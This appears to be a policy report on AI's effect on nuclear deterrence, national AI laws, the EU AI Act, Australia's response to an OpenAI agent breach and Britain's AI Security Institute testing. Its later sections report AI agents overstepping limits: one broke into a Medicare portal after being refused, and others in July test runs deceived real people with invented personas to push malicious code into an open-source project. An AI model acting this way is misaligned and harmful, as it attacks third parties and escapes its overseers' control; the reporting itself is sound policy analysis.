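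The hardware is good evidence that Russia sends such systems into combat. It doesn't show how often a V2U has chosen a target on its own, and Ukraine has an interest in making Russian drones look sophisticated. Most Russian attack drones still have a pilot, and many trail a fibre-optic cable so that jamming cannot break the connection. Both sides in Ukraine use autonomy, usually for the last stretch of a flight, after an operator has picked the target.

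Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of Russia's space agency, said in early 2023 that Marker ground robots would hunt Western tanks in Ukraine, but there is no public evidence that they did. In October 2025 Putin announced a successful test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. The project is real, but people outside Russia don't know how much the drone could decide by itself after weeks out of contact.

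India used loitering munitions against Pakistan in May 2025, during the air campaign it called Operation Sindoor. These drones circle before diving at a target, and one type, the Israeli Harop, can home in on a radar's signal without an operator, which is an old and narrow form of autonomy. An automated network called Akashteer combined radar data for Indian air-defence units. In October 2025, an Indian general, Rajiv Kumar Sahni, said the army had used 23 AI applications during the fighting and that one had identified enemy positions with 94% accuracy. Nobody outside the army has checked the figure, and Sahni did not explain what counted as an error.

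India's army uses AI to pick out people and vehicles in camera, radar and drone footage along the borders with Pakistan and China. The Indian press reported about 140 such systems by 2023. Soldiers decide how to respond to alerts. The defence ministry's July 2022 list of 75 AI products is weaker evidence of what is in use because it mixed prototypes with systems in service.

There is no public evidence that India or Russia lets AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but the danger that worries nuclear strategists can arise even if neither country does.

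### How AI could weaken a nuclear deterrent

A state has a *second-strike capability* if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. An enemy that expects retaliation has little reason to attack first, and a government that trusts its forces to survive can wait before responding to a warning of attack. Fixed silos are easy to find, so states put some of their missiles on trucks and submarines and rely on the enemy not knowing where they are.

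AI could help an enemy find mobile missiles and nuclear-armed submarines. Satellites, drones and listening posts already collect more images and signals than analysts can study. A model can search all of this data, detect that a missile convoy has left its garrison, and combine a blurred radar image with a radio signal and a tyre track to help locate it. At sea, it could look for a submarine's faint traces in data from many sensors. Before the recent progress in AI, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors, computers and missile accuracy had already made nuclear forces much easier to destroy.

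A launcher truck that travels at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres during a 20-minute missile flight, far enough to survive a warhead aimed at its old position. An attacker therefore has to follow the truck continuously or redirect the missile in flight, and do this for nearly every launcher at the same time.

The defender may react long before anyone can carry out a disarming attack. If its leaders suspect that their hidden forces can now be found, they can build more weapons, send more of them out on patrol, or keep them ready to fire at short notice. They can plan to launch as soon as radar shows an apparent attack, before confirming that it is real. They can also authorise commanders in the field in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Each of these steps makes a disarming attack harder but an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

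Time to check a warning matters because false alarms happen. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve more than five missiles. AI in the warning system might have caught the error, or it might have presented the same error with a confident estimate and a recommendation, giving an officer less reason to doubt it.

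### Russia after New START

New START, the last treaty that limited Russian and American nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also allowed up to 18 inspections a year and required regular data exchanges. Much of this verification had already ended, because inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

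Each government now has to estimate more of the other's forces from a distance. Better image analysis could make those estimates more accurate and partly replace inspectors, but the same analysis can also be used for targeting. An inspector's count of the warheads on a missile at its base doesn't reveal where that missile will be during a war, but a model that can track mobile launchers well enough to count them might.

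Russia has thousands of warheads, roughly 200 road-mobile launchers and about a dozen ballistic-missile submarines, so it could lose most of them and still destroy any attacker. Its weak points are its bombers and its early-warning network. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hidden in lorries damaged or destroyed strategic bombers at several Russian air bases. Ukraine's security service said AI helped some of the drones continue when they lost their signal. Ukrainian drones had also hit early-warning radars in 2024. Russia did not respond to either set of attacks with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that its leaders remain confident in the rest of their arsenal.

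In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if it lost its leadership. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that the system still existed. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed, a small crew in a bunker could launch the surviving missiles. Perimeter may have calmed Soviet leaders by reducing their need to fire on an uncertain warning. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version but decided against it. Replacing the crew with software would remove the last people who could notice that something was wrong.

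The dialogue on nuclear risk that the leaders of Russia, China and the United States announced in Shenzhen would be a natural place to discuss keeping people in nuclear command systems such as Perimeter. Russia would give up little by promising to do so. But nobody could verify the promise, because a program that advises a crew may differ from one that replaces it by only a few lines of code.

### India between Pakistan and China

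India has fewer warheads to lose in an attack than Russia does. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, estimated in January 2025 that India had about 180, compared with 170 for Pakistan and at least 600 for China. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and for years it was thought to store most of its warheads apart from their missiles. That arrangement is safe if the weapons can survive an attack.

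India's missile submarines are meant to guarantee that some of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. India had two in service by late 2024, and a third was due to follow. With so few, it may have only one on patrol, or none. If China learned to track that one submarine, India would immediately lose the safest part of its deterrent. India could respond by building more submarines and by keeping warheads on its missiles at all times. SIPRI thinks India may already have begun keeping warheads on missiles.

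Pakistan would consider what the same changes meant for its own forces. Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019) that India was acquiring more accurate missiles and better surveillance than it needed for retaliation alone, and that some officials were interested in being able to destroy Pakistan's arsenal first. Pakistan does not promise to avoid first use, and it has short-range nuclear missiles for use against an invading army. It says that central authorities control them. If it came to believe that Indian drones and satellites could find its launchers, it would have reason to disperse them early in a crisis and let officers nearer the front decide whether to fire them. In this way, better Chinese sensing could make Pakistan's weapons less secure even if India had not decided to threaten them.

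A missile can fly between India and Pakistan in minutes. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. The Pakistani air force tracked it, and the government waited before asking for an explanation. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time. If India had fired the missile during the fighting of May 2025, a warning system designed for speed would have given Pakistani commanders much less time to wait.

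India's promise that humans will decide is therefore useful, but it covers the least likely failure. Limiting how quickly anyone must act would help more. India and Pakistan already notify each other of ballistic-missile tests and exchange lists of nuclear sites every January. They could add a promise not to use AI to recommend nuclear launches, or extend the notifications to cruise missiles, without waiting for a UN resolution that no nuclear-armed state supports. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, likewise finds that rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the UN General Assembly can achieve.

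### The sceptics' case

Many specialists doubt that AI will expose hidden forces any time soon. Sea water absorbs light and radio waves within a short distance, and a quiet submarine can be fainter than the noise of waves, shrimp and merchant ships. A model can find a weak signal in noisy data only if that signal reached a sensor. Navies also have few recordings of enemy missile submarines and none of a nuclear war, so a model would have little to learn from.

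The defender can use AI as well. Edward Geist of RAND, an American research organisation, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help deception more than detection. Decoy trucks, false radio traffic and altered images could fill an enemy's system with false targets. But a state that had seen its rival's model fail in an exercise would be unlikely to risk its cities by relying on the model to fail again.

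Destroying every mobile launcher would also be difficult. Suppose that 100 launchers have dispersed and that the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, five survive. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Even at 99% per launcher, at least one survives in nearly two cases out of three, and a single launcher may carry several warheads. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made a similar argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, adding that the attacker would also need missile defences good enough to stop any surviving missiles.

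This calculation is much more reassuring for Russia than for India. If a country has only one submarine at sea, an enemy with a 95% chance of finding and destroying it has a 95% chance of eliminating the country's whole force at sea. The calculation also assumes that the chances of finding each launcher are independent, but if an enemy broke the communications that all the launchers use, it might locate most of them together.

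The sceptics are probably right that no state will be able to disarm Russia in the next few years. But the dangerous period could begin before the technology works, because it depends on fear of being disarmed, and a government under pressure can overestimate its enemy. A rival's claims about its sensing would also be hard to disprove, since satellite photographs can't show what AI models it has.

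### Nuclear weapons and sabotage as leverage over AI

Nuclear weapons could also give a state influence over whichever country leads in AI, according to an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Its premise is that American companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that other countries could then become powerless. The essay advises those countries to secure access to frontier models by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and keeping the option of siding with China. It recommends that they later demand that the United States build a superintelligence that refuses to attack or dominate them. A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, would strengthen that demand by making a country difficult to crush. The essay also suggests that allies obtain "kill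 switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington cut off their access.

The essay focuses on liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, of which only Britain has nuclear weapons. It acknowledges its plan's main weakness, which is that the promise would hold only if the United States could not retrain, replace or switch off the system. That would permanently transfer power to a machine. Other countries would also find it very hard to verify that no way around the promise remained.

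In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, set out a proposal that suits Russia better, which they called *mutual assured AI malfunction*. A state that fears a rival is about to gain decisive superiority through AI can sabotage the rival's project. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies, and at the extreme bomb data centres. If every power knows this, none gains much from racing ahead. They thought such a stand-off already existed in outline, and wanted governments to make it more stable by agreeing on warnings and inspections and by building data centres far from cities.

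Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is visible and everyone knows what it means. Progress in AI is mostly invisible from outside. A laboratory could make a decisive advance on its existing computers with a better algorithm, so a rival might attack too late or attack a harmless project. Developers can copy a model to many places, so losing one data centre may delay them only by weeks. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have argued that threatening sabotage could be much less stable than nuclear deterrence. A government that expected an attack on its data centres might also hide its work, which would make safety inspections harder.

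Russia has capable hackers, and its missiles can reach any data centre in the United States. Covert sabotage is the more believable threat because a missile attack on American soil would risk a nuclear war, in which Russia would lose far more than it could lose from being behind in AI. Russia could also carry out sabotage without mentioning nuclear weapons. Sabotage could slow an American project, but it could not improve the project's safeguards or give Russia a model of its own.

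India lacks even that option. Its longest-range missile in service, Agni-V, has a stated range of a little over 5,000 kilometres, less than half the distance to the American mainland. India also depends on American models and chips. Its nuclear weapons can deter China from using an AI advantage to threaten India's survival. That is valuable, but it gives India no leverage over AI developers in California.

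Nuclear weapons also seem to be better for preventing attacks than for extracting concessions. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 demanding that another state give something up, and found that nuclear powers succeeded no more often than others. A threat to start a nuclear war over access to an AI model or over its design would be harder to believe than most of those. It would be more credible if the state leading in AI were about to make retaliation impossible, because the country making the threat would then have little left to lose. But a miscalculation would also be most dangerous then, and the leading state's AI might already have found the missiles behind the threat.

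## What twenty jurisdictions without frontier developers have put into law

Governments usually try to influence foreign companies through law. By the summer of 2026, nearly every large economy without a frontier developer had published some rule or guidance on general-purpose AI, but most of it is advisory. Only the EU clearly requires developers of the most capable models to test them, and it has been able to penalize those that refuse only since August 2026.

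### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues compared AI laws by provision, meaning each separate duty, ban or official task in a legal text. Most comparisons list which documents each country has, which shows little about who must do what. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites in twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. They chose the sample for regional spread and for the languages they could read, then checked that it was varied using a score for economic, military and diplomatic weight (Kenya has the lowest score and France the highest). The sample includes India but not Russia, so the figures exclude Russia's AI law of July 2026.

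The researchers looked at four areas, which follow a model from development to accident:

- *Systemic risk assessment*: whether anyone must work out if a model could seriously harm a whole sector or society.
- *Evaluation and verification*: whether anyone must test a model or check claims about it.
- *Prohibitions and monitoring*: which uses or abilities the law bans, and who watches for breaches.
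- *Serious incident reporting*: whether anyone must notify an authority after a grave harm, such as a death or lasting damage to critical infrastructure.

The 101 texts in scope contain 382 provisions. The researchers also recorded 205 absences, where a completed search found nothing in an area. In an ordinary database of laws, a country without a reporting duty looks the same as a country that nobody searched. A recorded absence is less certain than a provision, because a better search might overturn it.

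| Coverage of the four areas | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| All four, with more than one provision in each | EU, Britain, Australia, Japan, Brazil |
| All four, with a single provision in at least one | India, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya |
| All four, but only because EU law applies directly | France, Germany |
| Three | Canada, Chile, Israel, Taiwan, UAE |
| One or two | Nigeria, Peru, Switzerland |
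| None | South Africa |

Sixteen jurisdictions cover at least three of the four areas, and eleven cover all four, but very little is needed for an area to count as covered. Kenya's only entry under incident reporting is a promise in its national strategy to create a reporting channel. All of Chile's and Nigeria's provisions are in bills that their parliaments have not passed. Only five jurisdictions have more than one provision in every area.

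The study is a working paper with some inconsistencies. The number of jurisdictions covering at least three areas is sixteen in the abstract but fifteen in the conclusion. Taiwan may explain the difference, since it has an evaluation provision according to the summary table but none according to the text. An AI model proposed the coding for about four-fifths of the records, though a researcher checked each one against the original text and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. Schwab and colleagues built their four areas partly from the EU's own law, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. They left out defence and national security, where many rules are secret.

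A more important limit is that the study records what a text requires, not what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the UAE, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. The figures may therefore understate the effect of "non-binding" rules, at least on companies that a ministry or regulator already supervises.

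### Mostly advice

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

Less than 22% of this law bears on catastrophic risk. All twelve of Britain's binding provisions are in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Across the sample, Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, mostly on manipulation, harm to children and violations of rights. Countries already had laws on these subjects and could extend them to AI. Ninety of the prohibitions cover a use of AI, and only 24 cover a model's capabilities. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities.

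Rules on testing are common but weak. The study counts 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them in binding law. Ninety allow or require an organisation to assess itself. Most provisions name a type of test without specifying what result would count as a failure. Only two texts, the EU's code of practice and the published approach of Britain's AI Security Institute, call for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do. That is the obvious thing to measure if the worry is that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

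Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy and defines middle powers by their wealth, thinks these states cannot restrain frontier development and should concentrate on how their own people and companies use AI. The survey shows that most of them already do. This focus is sensible for deepfakes or unfair lending, where a domestic regulator can find the company responsible, but much less adequate for a model that causes damage before anyone has sold it.

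### The EU's AI Act

The EU sets two levels of duty for developers of general-purpose models. All developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models that carry "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

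The developer of a model in the stricter class must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks the tests reveal. The developer must also secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

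A code of practice from 2025 explains in detail how to meet the stricter duties, but it binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta refused. Signatories can use it to help show that they comply with the law. Only formal technical standards could give them a legal presumption of compliance, and nobody has yet finished one for general-purpose models. The law also lets developers do their own testing.

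The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company that depends on European customers, this could be a heavier penalty than the fine.

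The Commission first used these powers on 29 August, when it sent two sets of formal questions, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 other companies had to account for missing summaries of their training data. False or incomplete answers can lead to fines, and if the answers are inadequate, the Commission can run its own evaluation of the model.

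The summer's accidents then gave the Commission a harder case. Euronews covered it in mid-October (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). As far as is known, the Commission has only asked questions so far. That is normal for the first four months of a new regime, but nobody has yet seen whether the Commission would fine an American developer or remove its model from sale.

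### South Korea's act and Brazil's bill

South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the survey whose binding law sets a computing threshold for models. Its Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to assess and manage risks throughout the life of any model that meets three conditions. The model must be state of the art, pose a severe risk and exceed 10²⁶ training operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's stricter duties but not these South Korean ones.

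Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the Korean act requires developers to evaluate their models. In their abstract they find no binding evaluation duty on a developer outside the EU, but in their chapter on testing they count Article 30 of the act as one. The contradiction probably arises because Article 30 is part of a binding law but only requires companies to *endeavour* to have high-impact AI certified before they offer it. The abstract is closer to the truth, because such a duty is hard to breach.

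South Korea's act also names no catastrophic risk and creates no channel for reporting incidents. The country's only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for banks and other financial companies. The act's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

Brazil's general AI bill is much more ambitious. It would make developers assess risks, evaluate their models and report serious incidents, with fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) for each violation. But it lets regulators set the deadline for incident reports, and it has been in Congress since 2023. Kenya, Nigeria and Chile have similar bills, and none of these countries has a large AI industry. Schwab and colleagues wonder whether governments regulate less when they have an industry to protect, but twenty cases are too few to tell.

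In the meantime, a resolution by the governing council of Brazil's judiciary requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, and the council can order corrections. In the whole survey, only this resolution and two provisions of EU law set both a deadline for reports and a consequence for missing it.

### How a market can bind a foreign company

A government has no direct power over a company whose staff, computers and models are all abroad, but it can forbid the company to sell to its citizens. In a simple model, the company obeys a safety rule if complying costs less than the profit it would lose by leaving the market.

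Suppose a developer earns $300 million a year in a country and keeps $100 million after costs. (All figures here are illustrative.) The government demands an independent evaluation and prompt incident reports, which cost the company $10 million a year. The company complies, because it would still keep $90 million, whereas leaving would earn it nothing. In a country with a hundredth of the sales, the company makes $1 million, and the same demands would leave it with a $9 million loss. It would rather leave, unless the small country accepts the evaluation the company has already paid for elsewhere. Several small countries could also set the same demands together.

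The company's third choice is to stay and ignore the rule. If its worldwide turnover is $40 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion, and even a 5% chance of paying it is an expected cost of $60 million, six times the cost of compliance. If the maximum fine is $20,000, as in South Korea, the company saves money by paying it. So a company complies when doing so costs less than both the profit it would lose by leaving and the penalty it expects for disobeying. Neither a large market with weak penalties nor a small market with severe ones meets both conditions.

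The EU meets both on paper. In August 2026 the Commission decided that ChatGPT had enough European users (more than 45 million a month) to fall under the extra duties of a separate law on online platforms, with fines of up to 6% of global revenue. *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was preparing to comply, and that Washington is putting pressure on the EU, claiming that it unfairly targets American companies. This pressure can lower the expected penalty. If a developer believes that the Commission will hesitate to fine it for fear of American retaliation, the 5% in the example falls, and below 1% disobeying becomes cheaper than complying.

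If the company leaves, the country's hospitals, banks and programmers also lose a tool that their competitors abroad still have, so a government's threat to exclude a leading model is less believable when there is no good substitute. This is another reason why demands that place little burden on the developer are the easiest to enforce.

### Who else benefits

If a developer complies with one jurisdiction's law, people in other countries may gain nothing. Christoph argued that companies can comply separately in each jurisdiction, so a developer can write more paperwork for Europe and sell the same model everywhere.

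Iradukunda's reply, that the EU's code acts on the model itself, is strongest when separate versions of a model are expensive to maintain. Suppose a developer has to train its model to refuse certain dangerous requests. Keeping a separate version for Europe would cost it $80 million a year, because it would have to test, update and run two models. Giving everyone the safer version would lose it $30 million in sales outside Europe. The developer therefore gives everyone the safer version, and Kenyans get a protection that their own parliament has not passed. If a separate version cost less than the lost sales, only Europeans would get the protection.

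Which figure is larger depends on the safeguard. Changes made during training are expensive to duplicate, so Iradukunda is probably right about them. A filter that checks requests before they reach the model is a separate program, so a developer can turn it on in one country and off in another. Developers can also set different release dates for different countries. American companies have repeatedly launched AI products in Europe months later than at home, and during those months a European rule doesn't protect people outside Europe.

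Compliance documents can also help other countries if they are allowed to see them. A test that a company runs to meet EU rules may reveal a fault that the company then fixes for all users. Iradukunda suggests that other governments keep their own records of serious incidents and send them to the EU's AI Office, which could use its powers to demand an explanation or restrict the model. Countries without leverage over developers could then benefit from the EU's. But Iradukunda says the AI Office has too few staff for its existing work, and the office would decide which foreign complaints to pursue.

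### The Medicare portal

An accident in Australia shows how these rules work in practice. In June 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model as an agent by giving it questions about public spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on almost 100 pages of official emails and messages. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it got the server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

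The agent took aggregate statistics and file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It is more worrying that when the website refused the agent's requests, the agent looked for a way around the refusal.

Almost three months passed before anyone told the government:

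| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tip-offs |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
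| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

OpenAI said it had spent the weeks after its discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government was also slow, taking nine days to pass the news from an inbox to the prime minister's office. The responsible minister was told in a briefing on 18 September that the breach had no regulatory implications.

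No binding Australian rule on AI required OpenAI to report the breach. Schwab and colleagues had counted 45 Australian provisions on general-purpose AI, the most outside the EU, but only two were about reporting incidents, and the one that applied to developers was guidance. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation to report a serious leak of personal data it held, but this agent had taken no personal data. Schwab and colleagues had warned of this gap in rules borrowed from other fields, under which an AI failure that leaks no personal data and interrupts no service may not have to be reported, however alarming it is.

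European law would probably not have helped either. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", which it defines by their results, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. Looking at some file names falls well short of that. The code of practice goes further and gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model. It is debatable whether this breach was serious enough and whether the code covers an unreleased model in a test. Even if the code did apply, the report would have gone to Brussels.

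India's cyber agency requires organisations to report certain incidents within six hours of noticing them. That rule would not have worked here because Services Australia had not noticed the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

Requiring the developer, OpenAI, to report within 72 hours of its own discovery would have done more, because the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. No reporting deadline could have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed. Earlier discovery would require the developer to monitor its agents during testing.

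### The inquiry and the planned Australian law

A joint parliamentary committee that was already examining AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had learnt to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and it told the committee it would welcome a duty to report them. Anthropic said it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

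Six days later the committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair wrote jointly to the prime minister. They asked for independent audits of leading AI companies and deadlines for incident reports, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. They also wanted Australia's signals intelligence agency to get early access to any frontier model trained in the country.

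On 10 November, the Australian government announced plans for rules that would apply to "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia", according to ministers quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. This condition for market access covers the company as well as its products. Companies would have to keep security controls at every stage of development, report incidents rapidly and let outsiders evaluate their models. A rule about how companies conduct their tests could cover the Medicare agent, which a rule about products on sale would have missed because the agent ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

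A new regulator would impose penalties, and the AI Safety Institute would assess the models. According to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, reportable incidents would include "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct the developer did not intend. That reporting trigger fits the Medicare case far better than one based on deaths or damage.

On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review but has not published the full report. One recommendation is to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence for a company that took no reasonable steps to stop harm done by its model (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). It is not clear whether anyone committed a crime under existing law.

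The committee's final report then made 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes evaluators who would work inside the laboratories with "employee-like access". Companies that train models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of safety institutes. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using a company's own incident reports to penalise it, because a company that expects a fine for every report has a reason not to look closely for incidents. Regulators could still investigate independently.

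None of this is law yet. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has given no starting date and no threshold for which companies or models the rules would cover. The plan calls for reporting "rapidly" but sets no deadline, so it has so far only three of the four things that Schwab and colleagues look for in a reporting duty: a recipient, a triggering event and a penalty. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asks where the government will find people able to test frontier models.

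Australia has about 28 million people, so developers could leave its market more easily than Europe's. Incident reports are cheap to produce, and OpenAI has already said it would accept them, so that part of the plan will probably work if parliament passes it. Permanent evaluators inside a San Francisco laboratory would cost a developer more money and make its secrets harder to protect. Australia is unlikely to secure them on its own unless the companies have already agreed to admit evaluators for someone else.

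## Britain's AI Security Institute: influence through testing

Britain has employed people who can test frontier models since 2023, in what is now the AI Security Institute, while Australia still has to find them. The institute's staff often examine leading American models before their public release. The institute has influence because it knows things about these models that most governments have to take on trust. But it depends on the developers for that knowledge, and in September 2026 Anthropic reportedly released a model without letting the institute test it first.

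### A laboratory inside the civil service

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government set up in April 2023 with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute after the Bletchley summit that November, and the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) calls it the world's first government-backed AI safety body. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. That year the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

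The institute has no statutory powers of its own, so it cannot stop a model's release. It is a government directorate that moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet in July 2026, according to the press release *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, said in April that the institute's role was to build evidence to inform the government's decisions. He said regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

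Developers voluntarily give the institute access to their models and let it switch off the filters that block dangerous requests from ordinary customers. With the filters off, the institute can test for abilities that would be available to anyone who stole a model or got past its filters. The institute reports its findings to the developer and publishes some of them. According to Hansard, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute tests models against "clear red lines", including self-replication and deception, but no British law requires a particular response if a model crosses one.

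### Simulated attacks on a company network

The institute's best-known test is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and considered too dangerous for public release because of its skill at finding software flaws. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of exercise. In the simpler kind, a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

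The harder exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring it to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. Three successes would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The increase from three could be luck, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had finished before, in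 three of ten attempts.

The simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones because nobody defends them and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. But the test probably also understated the danger, because the model was still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit for each attempt.

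Repeated tests also show how fast models are improving. In November 2025 the institute estimated that their cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

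### The July runs

In late July 2026 the institute compared an existing simulated network with a new one. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with the developers' cyber filters off and the internet open so that the agents could download tools. The institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

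Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models did nothing similar in their 44 runs. These figures suggest a large difference between models, but the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

The institute had given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules. But this is only part of the explanation, since agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. The institute could not establish when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. The runs are good evidence that agents can deceive strangers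 to finish a task without being told to deceive them, but they give little indication of how often agents would do so in ordinary use.

They also showed that a government tester can create the danger it is looking for. The actions began on 25 July, but security staff didn't notice unusual traffic until 28 July. They stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute informed GitHub, the platform where most of this happened, and published its account a week after the discovery. That was much faster than OpenAI notified Australia about the Medicare breach.

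### What changed because of the tests

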